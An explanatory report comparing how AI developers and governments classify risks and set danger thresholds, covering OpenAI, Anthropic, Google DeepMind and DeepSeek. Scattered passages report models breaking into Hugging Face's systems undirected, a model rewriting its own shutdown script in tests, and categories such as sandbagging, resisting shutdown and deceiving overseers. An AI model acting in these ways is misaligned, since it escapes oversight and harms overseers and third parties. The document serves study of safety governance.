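*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes capability as a poor proxy for human impact, because models with similar capability scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes for their users. This is a good argument against relying on ability scores, such as exam results, but a weak one against testing models by themselves. Differences in behaviour are a property of the models, so a test designed to detect them could do so. Weidinger and colleagues would count such a test as part of the capability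 layer.

In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues considered the methods for replacing real users with simulated ones too immature to support responsible decisions. Models have improved a lot since then, but researchers would still have to compare simulated users with real ones before trusting the results.

### China's three categories and F-Secure's nineteen layers

China's AI Safety Governance Framework also works outward from the technology. Version 1.0 had two main categories, risks inherent in the technology and risks in its application, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that Version 2.0, from September 2025, has a third category for derivative risks, the wider consequences for society. The framework matters because its publisher is China's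 most influential AI standards body, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). They see growing concern in the new version about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

A model's tendency to flatter its users would presumably be an inherent risk. A company's decision to sell that model to lonely people would be a risk in application, and the decline of the card club would be a derivative risk. These categories closely resemble DeepMind's layers of capability, interaction and systemic impact, but the two schemes have different uses. Evaluators use the DeepMind layers to decide where to look, and one risk can appear in all of them. The Chinese categories sort risks by origin, so whoever applies them has to decide which category each risk belongs in. For the companion app, that means deciding whether dependence comes mainly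 from the model or from the way the company sells it, and the company and its regulator may disagree about that.

The word "derivative" also implies that harm runs from technology to society. But the loneliness that created a market for the app existed before the app did, and none of the three headings obviously covers it.

The AI Harms Taxonomy from F-Secure (2026), a Finnish company that sells security software to consumers, divides the route from AI to person much more finely. F-Secure announced the taxonomy in November. It traces how each of 26 harms reaches a consumer, and it has five types of relationship, nineteen intermediary layers and 24 defences for different points along the way, according to Telecompaper's *F-Secure publishes 'AI Harms Taxonomy' to highlight risks to consumers*.

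Tracing a path this way can reveal causes that are easy to overlook in a three-layer model. With the companion app, a path might run from the model to the app's notification settings, to the phone's lock screen, and to a man who had meant to go to sleep. The notification schedule is one of the easiest things to change, but testers who examine the model's replies will not see it, and users may not think to mention it in an interview.

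This kind of map is limited because each path ends at a consumer. The other card players are not consumers of the app, so they have no natural place in it. That boundary is reasonable for a firm whose products protect individual customers, and the firm promises in the title of its announcement to show where to stop the harms. A government that adopted the same map would need to add effects on everyone else.

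### Stages in a model's life

Another way to order risks is by the stage of development at which they arise. China's Framework 2.0 sorts its risks by origin but takes this approach in its safety guidelines, which give technical recommendations for each stage of the lifecycle, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. During internal deployment, it tests whether the models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend, and monitors them closely. During external deployment, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale.

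The middle stage is useful because a simple division into before and after deployment has no separate place for it, and a model that a company's own staff use every day can already do damage. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

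The stages don't match the layers one to one, so research can't simply be paired with capability, or external deployment with society. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the models were still under internal testing, but the damage occurred at another company.

The companion chatbot has the opposite problem. Its developer's employees might use it for several weeks before release, but they have colleagues to talk to all day and know they are testing a product, so even a careful internal trial would probably find little dependence. Most of the evidence would come months after release, and only if someone was collecting it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment after deployment and names post-release monitoring as one source of information. For slow harms, this monitoring matters more than anything a developer can learn before launch.

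### Layers of safeguards

OpenAI calls its arrangement "defense in depth", a term for layers of safeguards rather than layers of risk. A company learns a good deal by studying its companion app at the capability, interaction and systemic layers, but it doesn't protect anyone until it changes something.

How much protection several safeguards give together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose the companion app has three. The developer trains the model to encourage outside friendships, a filter blocks clingy replies, and a monitor flags users who seem to be withdrawing from other people. Each misses 10% of the cases that it should catch. If the misses are independent, the share of cases that get past all three is

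0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

That is 10 cases in 10,000. Now add a 5% chance, in any given case, of one shared failure that defeats all three safeguards together. In the other 95% of cases they work independently as before, so the share that gets through is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

This is roughly 510 cases in 10,000, about fifty times as many. Nearly all of them come from the shared failure, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only from about 5.1% to about 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it to about 2.6%.

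Safeguards can also fail together when none of them has broken down, because some cases are harder than others. For example, a cheerful man who never complains of being lonely is a hard case for both the filter and the monitor. If half of all cases are hard, and each of the three safeguards misses 1% of the easy cases and 19% of the hard ones, each safeguard misses 10% of cases on average. The share that passes all three is (0.01³ + 0.19³) ÷ 2, or about 0.34%, which is more than three times the 0.1% expected if the safeguards failed independently.

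These rates are invented, and real ones are scarce. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the second *International AI Safety Report* finds that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that evidence of how well they work in real conditions is limited. Shared failures are plausible. All three of the companion app's safeguards might rely on one AI model's judgement of what dependence looks like. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that having models from the same family evaluate each other can amplify their common blind spots, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI.

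Developers can reduce this danger by choosing safeguards that work in different ways, including some outside their own control. The Singapore agenda originally covered risk assessment, safe development and control after deployment. Because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough, its 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that the other measures do not prevent. A family doctor who asks patients how they spend their evenings could be a safeguard of this kind. She doesn't rely on the company's definition of dependence, so she has some chance of noticing people its filter and monitor both miss.

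## Which dangers developers' safety frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks cover only a few of the dangers that researchers have catalogued. The MIT repository has 24 subdomains of risk, while OpenAI closely tracks three areas of capability and Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Both companies keep their lists short on purpose and have published criteria for what to include.

### How OpenAI decides what to track

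Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a list of Tracked Categories, the capabilities that the company measures for every major release. A capability belongs on the list if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
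- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

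A model might be able to coach someone with basic technical training through making a known pathogen. The pathway is easy to describe, and OpenAI has tests for five stages of it, from the first idea to the release of the agent. An outbreak could kill thousands, and infections can't be undone. Biological weapons are much older than AI, so the risk meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion only because of who could now make one. Whether a risk counts as new therefore depends a good deal on how the company words the outcome. "Fraud" is ancient, for example, but "fraud by one person against a million people at once, each in their own language" may well be new.

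The list covers three capabilities, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement fits the criteria least well, since faster research doesn't injure anyone by itself. OpenAI argues that a rapid acceleration could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight could identify them, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. That worry is reasonable, but a harm that is hard to predict is also hard to trace along a causal pathway. OpenAI must therefore have used some judgement here, which is consistent with its description of the whole process as a "holistic risk assessment".

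Capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm go into the Research Categories, of which there are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently on safety tests than in real conditions
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
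- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI sets capability thresholds for each Tracked Category and promises safeguards when a model crosses them. For a Research Category, it promises mainly to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the capability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

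Nuclear weapons pass the test of severity, and the first version of OpenAI's framework tracked them. OpenAI moved them to the research list in 2025 because it cannot fully study a subject in which the relevant expertise is classified, and because building a bomb also requires fissile material, which no chatbot can supply. The first reason concerns measurement rather than danger, so a severe risk can get the weaker set of promises because the company has no good test for it.

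The July break-in at Hugging Face closely matches the description of long-range autonomy, since the models carried out a cyberattack that nobody had directed them to make. OpenAI had anticipated something like it in its framework's entry for cybersecurity, which warns that a capable hacking model with long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Yet *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned hacking model before "large-scale internal deployment", but a test run arguably isn't one, so it is unclear whether those safeguards were required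 here.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and it kept using the existing version in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, designates Astra as the first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Four weeks later OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the lists from April 2025 remain in effect.

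### Anthropic's four rows, and the missing one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It sets out its thresholds in a table with four rows:

1. Non-novel chemical and biological weapons: the AI system could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
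2. Novel chemical and biological weapons: the system could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon, one with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.
3. Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access, and it has enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
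4. Automated research and development in key domains: the system could take over everything that big, leading research teams do, or speed it up enormously, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

Unlike the other rows, the row on misaligned systems depends partly on how a company uses the model. The same model could fall under this row if a company lets it help train its successor, but not if a company uses it to answer customers' emails.

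The policy has no row for cyberattack and gives no specific reason for the omission. It says only that Anthropic wants to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that other policies and research address other concerns. The closest thing to an explanation is an appendix to the first Risk Report that Anthropic published under this policy, in February 2026, which lists its criteria for choosing threat models. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI has a clear role beyond that of other technologies. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and how much early warning a threat would give, since less warning strengthens the case for prevention.

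The first of these criteria draws on expected damages, which are calculated by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. In an invented example, an attack with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, compared with 500 for a run of smaller attacks certain to kill 500 people a year. This reasoning gives engineered pandemics priority over hospital ransomware, even though the ransomware is already happening. The historical check supports the same ranking, because cyberattacks are very common but have rarely killed on the scale of a pandemic.

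Presumably that is roughly why cyber has no row, but Anthropic has not said so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 edition. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them. That edition again has only three threat models, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

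Anthropic's conduct supports Mowshowitz. A commentary on the same edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how the company held a model back from general release until it had stronger safeguards, and launched Project Glasswing to help secure critical software. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have the same trained parameters, but Fable 5 blocks more kinds of request and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Anthropic's criteria for a successful attempt to copy its models' abilities also include skill at cyber-offence. Its draft proposal for legislation lists offensive cyber operations among the four catastrophic risks that the law should prioritise.

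Anthropic acted on cyber risk even though the table had no row for it, so the omission doesn't show neglect. With a row, outsiders could have read beforehand what level of hacking ability would lead the company to restrict a model, and checked afterwards whether it did.

### What each framework includes

OpenAI wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. When it was published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two frameworks have separate rows below because their lists of risks differ. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table gives the versions that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared in November 2025, and later revisions may have changed which risks they cover.

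| Framework and version | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Automated AI research | Loss of control or misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes | Research only | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Listed, threat models in development | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes, mostly exploratory | Listed, no tiers |
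| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under advanced autonomy | Under advanced autonomy | No |
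| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only domain that appears in every row of the table. They fit the usual criteria especially well, since the damage is enormous and sudden and specialists already know what to test for. Manipulation has the weakest support of any domain, and developers disagree about it most openly.

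A "No" means only that the framework has no separate threshold or category for that danger. The company may still forbid the behaviour, train its models to refuse and ban people who attempt it. The columns also hide differences in wording. For example, Microsoft's advanced autonomy and Anthropic's misaligned systems overlap, but a model can be highly autonomous without being misaligned.

### The dispute over persuasion

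The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, but the second dropped it without moving it to the Research Categories. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also lists manipulation.

OpenAI gives three reasons. The main one is that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion does not fit the criteria. OpenAI does not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails, though the mention of severe harm suggests severity. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and points to its work on technical standards and state legislation for showing where content came from. Finally, it says that it handles persuasion elsewhere. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the change, lists the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description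 of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He quotes the old Critical threshold, which a model would meet if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could cause sudden and severe harm by talking a laboratory technician into handing over a pathogen, or an engineer into switching off a safeguard.

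Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides picturing different cases. OpenAI's reasons fit an influence campaign, in which many slightly persuasive messages shift opinion over months and reach depends as much on accounts, audiences and platforms as on the model. Mowshowitz is thinking of a far more persuasive model working on one person at a time. A safety framework should consider the second case even if no model is close to it, because thresholds are meant to describe abilities that models don't have yet. OpenAI partly covers it, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack needs it. But that definition counts persuasion only as a step in an autonomous attack, so it would exclude a human swindler using the same model.

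OpenAI's Research Categories are for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could contribute to severe harm, so even if persuasion fails the criteria, that doesn't explain why it isn't a Research Category. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's o3 model, when it assessed the company's argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least there. The model's answer is weak evidence, but the compromise is sensible. To reject it, OpenAI would have to argue either that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm at all, which seems hard to defend, or that its other policies already do everything a Research Category would.

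Google DeepMind narrowed the category by setting its threshold at models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, with harm on a severe scale. Advertising copy and ordinary political argument are well outside that. The narrower definition makes the category easier to defend against the objection about severity, but it also makes measurement harder. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's answers on a questionnaire, but it is much harder to show that the same model would change what large numbers of people do when the stakes are high, and researchers cannot ethically recreate those stakes in an experiment.

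OpenAI has since covered persuasion again, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework lists harmful manipulation, one of four risks named in the EU's code of practice, and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks on its list. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no tiers for it, and says that monitoring after deployment may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

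For influence campaigns, this is a good argument. A laboratory test can't show who will run a campaign or how many people will see it, whereas a company monitoring its own service may spot fifty accounts posting the same story. But monitoring starts only after people have begun to misuse the model, and it works only if the company hosts the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. If a developer plans to publish a model's parameters, testing before release is the only check it can be sure of carrying out.

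### Harms that are slow, cumulative or hard to measure

If OpenAI applied its criteria to dependence on a companion chatbot, the pathway to harm would count as plausible. If the app had 100 million users and one in 10,000 came to grave harm, that would be 10,000 people, enough to count as severe. The risk could also be net new, because no earlier product could hold personal conversations with so many people at so little cost.

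Under these criteria, a danger could injure more people than a terrorist attack and still not qualify. User dependence, for example, would probably fail on measurement, because good evidence of it takes months of following real users. It would also fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because the harm builds up gradually and the company can change the product.

The requirement is sensible in that a developer has time to respond after release if a harm arrives slowly and people can undo it, so it can save its strictest precautions for harms it would have no chance to correct. Anthropic prioritises threats that give little warning for similar reasons. But this reasoning assumes that somebody is measuring the slow harm and can separate AI's contribution from other causes, and that the company will act on the findings even when the harmful feature is popular. None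 of this is guaranteed. Slow harms can also be permanent. If a profession stops training beginners because AI does their work, fifteen years later it may have no experts left to teach anyone. Such a harm could count as irremediable under OpenAI's wording, but someone would have to recognise that early, while it still looked reversible.

Cumulative harms can also fall below a numerical bound. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes in its definition of systemic risk a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A million separate frauds of $5,000 each would cost $5 billion, but each one would fall far below that bound. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm doesn't mention single incidents, so the frauds could be counted together, but $5 billion is still far short of the hundreds of billions it requires.

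Developers reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many harms below its bar for severity, and that the high bar keeps attention on the worst risks. Anthropic likewise prefers to give a few threats extra attention rather than spread its effort across many. It points to separate teams working on child safety, self-harm, users' delusions and flattery by its models, and to its Economic Index, which tracks how AI affects jobs. Its usage policy forbids many of the harms that have no threshold. Results of this work appear in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes misuse the company disrupted in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of these areas, biological misuse, has a row in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The other six include cyberattacks, influence operations, fraud and attempts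 to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models.

The developers are right that a framework with forty thresholds would probably be worse than one with four. Each threshold needs a threat model, tests and people to run them, and a company that promised all of this for every known harm would do most of it badly. But the other policies usually work differently. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do, which helps little when the harm comes from millions of people using a product as intended. Research can detect that kind of harm, but it doesn't necessarily commit the company to anything. Anthropic describes its Economic Index as gathering data on AI's effects on jobs, and names no level of job loss at which it would change its plans. To show that it takes a slow harm as seriously as a sudden one, a company could publish such a level, name who is responsible for measuring the harm,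 and say what it would do if the harm reached that level.

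## How developers set danger levels

A company that tracks a danger must also decide how much of it is too much, and most developers use a ranked scale to do this. These scales have similar labels, but their ranks measure different things, and two companies use "critical" for quite different points.

### What a rank can measure

The developer of a hypothetical model that is good at breaking into computers could base its danger levels on any of four things. It could rank the model's capability, for example by whether the model can get into a well-defended network without help. It could rank the severity of the possible harm, so that a day without email comes below a week without electricity. It could rank its safeguards by how skilled an attacker they would stop. Or it could rank the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

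These rankings can change independently. If the developer restricts the model to twenty vetted researchers, the model is as capable as before and a power cut would be just as bad, but the safeguards are stronger and the residual risk is lower.

OpenAI has changed what its ranks measure. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it scored each model before and after safeguards and could release it only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower. Since 2025 it has ranked capability alone and judged separately whether the safeguards are good enough. A "medium" from 2024 may therefore take safeguards into account, unlike a "High" today.

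A High rank doesn't by itself prevent a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk but deployed it after training it to refuse dangerous requests, with real-time monitoring and action against accounts that broke the rules.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's original policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the company's first scale, AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. Each of the four biosafety levels is a set of precautions. Laboratories usually handle salmonella at level 2, while people who work with Ebola at level 4 may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Biologists rank the microbes themselves on a separate scale of risk groups.

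Each of Anthropic's ASLs originally stood for both a capability threshold and the safeguards that a model beyond it needed. This is simple, but it works badly for a model that is dangerous in only one respect. A model might be able to provide a great deal of information about pathogens but be useless at research, and a single number for the whole model doesn't show which safeguards it needs.

In October 2024 Anthropic redefined "ASL" to mean a group of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine when it needed them. In the same revision, it demoted one of the original thresholds, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a checkpoint that only prompted further testing. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first described didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time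 it had models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

Anthropic had been loosening the levels for more than a year when it rewrote the whole policy as version 3 in February 2026. It now says that a specific list of controls for future models is "overly rigid", and that it can't yet describe in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Each threshold now comes with a claim that a developer should be able to defend, instead of a list of controls. For the less demanding of the two weapons thresholds, the developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the more demanding one, the argument has to cover well-funded teams too.

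The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose a fixed level requires a filter on dangerous questions, and somebody discovers a phrase that gets past every such filter. The developer still meets the level because it has a filter, but it can no longer argue that the filter keeps the model safe. An argument can also become more demanding without a new level. For misaligned systems, Anthropic expects that at first it may be enough to argue mainly that the model isn't capable enough to do irreversible damage. As models improve, it expects to need evidence about whether they tend to deceive, as well as evidence from monitoring and from restrictions on what they can change.

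But a list is much easier to check than an argument. An inspector can see whether a company has installed a filter, whereas two competent people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the arguments. For now, its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate.

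Version 3 also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Critics have called this change breaking a promise. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers will determine the pace of development. That argument is about who a standard should bind, and it would apply equally to a standard made of fixed levels.

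Anthropic still uses the old term "ASL-3" for its existing safeguards, which include filters, access controls for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. It has promised to keep these safeguards at least as strong as they are now.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's framework has only two levels, both based on capability. A High model could add to existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open a new one. The framework calls for safeguards before a High model is released. For a Critical model, it also calls for them during development, since a sufficiently dangerous model could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

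For cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the company restates the Critical threshold, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

- Working alone, it can discover flaws of every degree of seriousness in many hardened systems that society depends on, and write zero-day exploits for them. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.
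- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither definition contains a number. If a model broke into six of ten hardened systems, OpenAI would still have to decide whether six was "many". The four failures would also be hard to interpret, because the model might succeed with better tools or another day to work.

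This uncertainty mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. After a few days of results and expert advice, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's parameters. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and arranged for its security staff to interrupt high-risk activity. Other models had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks before, and OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

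*Path to Astra* designated the model as Critical on 1 September. The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" took 25 days, and some of the most important precautions came at the start of that period. Acting before there is proof seems right as a rule for developers, because a company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous before securing it may get that proof from an accident.

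But developers may be unable to rule out Critical capability for any strong model, and the precaution would then put every strong model at the same rank. Critical is also the top of the scale, so a successor to Astra that was ten times better at hacking would get the same label.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind uses "critical" for the point at which concern begins. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as the levels at which a model poses heightened risk without added safeguards. A CCL is closer in function to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, so a reader who matched the two scales by their labels would think Google's models far more dangerous than they are.

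Google DeepMind describes what a model could do at each Critical Capability Level (CCL), tests for signs that a model is approaching it, and prepares a plan for when one does. Each level applies to a particular danger, so a model can reach the CCL for cyberattack without reaching the one for biological weapons. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had one part for misuse CCLs and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers didn't intend.

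The third version dates from 22 September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It combines several kinds of scale. Capability determines whether a model has reached a CCL. For protection against theft, Google DeepMind refers to security levels from the research institute RAND, which rank defences by how capable an attacker they can withstand. The decision to release depends on residual risk, which the company aims to keep "at acceptable levels". Its staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The company reviews the safety case before release.

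The combination is sensible because no single rank could answer all of these questions. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the framework doesn't specify the measures for each security level. The company says this is because it expects them to change substantially. Outsiders also can't check what counts as "acceptable".

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, sets its danger levels by comparing its models with other companies'. It publishes open-weight models, which it can't take back once people have downloaded them. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which governs when it may release a model's weights.

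DeepSeek assesses each candidate model in four domains: cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each domain, it compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that other companies offer only through controlled services. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) explains that the company doesn't use a single overall score because a model that is mediocre on average could still be the most dangerous in one domain.

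| Tier in a domain | Capability compared with other models | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
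| L3 | Equal to or above the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares a model's residual risk with a limit that it has said a model must not cross. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that for an L2 model, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Unlike a filter on DeepSeek's own servers, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is at least partly such a safeguard, since the training goes with the weights.

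For the same reason, DeepSeek turns those filters off when it tests any model it plans to release as open weights. ChinaTechNews describes an evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters and 40% without them. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights needs the second figure. DeepSeek therefore approves its online service and its open-weight releases separately, and a model can qualify for one without the other.

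DeepSeek sets a model's tier by its capability, but also considers whether the model tends to use that capability and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

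DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says they come from teams including management, security, legal, product and operations, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. So the people who approve a release are mostly employees of the company that wants to make it, though DeepSeek requires its evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep to their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models.

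### How a model can drop a tier without changing

The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change when another company releases a model. Suppose a DeepSeek candidate model scores 62 out of 100 on the company's cyberattack tests (all scores here are invented).

| Date of assessment | DeepSeek's candidate | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
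| 1 April, after a rival's release | 62 | 70 | 80 | L1 |

The candidate needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval in March but needs neither in April, although its hacking ability has not changed. The same can happen higher up the scale. A candidate that scores 82 is L3 while the leading controlled model scores 80, but becomes L2 if that model's successor scores 90.

The case for this arrangement is that it tracks what a release would add. In April, an attacker who wants a free hacking model can download the rival's, which is better, so DeepSeek would protect few people by withholding its own. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, similarly requires certain protections against theft only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market, since thieves have little reason to steal a model when they can download a stronger one for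 free.

Relative tiers are also practical because DeepSeek can run the same tests on two models and compare the results without first working out what score is dangerous, which nobody has done well. The reference models also improve over time, so the company doesn't need to rewrite its scale every few months.

But small increases in risk can add up. Suppose that an attacker using the rival's model would succeed in 10 attempts out of 100, and that DeepSeek's weaker model, which has different strengths, would make 2 of the 90 failed attempts succeed. Its release then raises the total from 10 to 12. Several more releases of this kind could produce a serious increase. According to 程, DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to record both marginal and cumulative contributions, which shows that the company has recognised the problem. It is less clear how a large cumulative figure would affect a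 model in L1.

The more serious objection is that the least careful developer can lower the requirements for everyone else. If a rival does no safety work and releases an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's next model can score 69 and still be L1. If other developers adopt the same rule, they can all publish models just below 70. None would have to ask whether 69 is safe, because each could point to the model already available.

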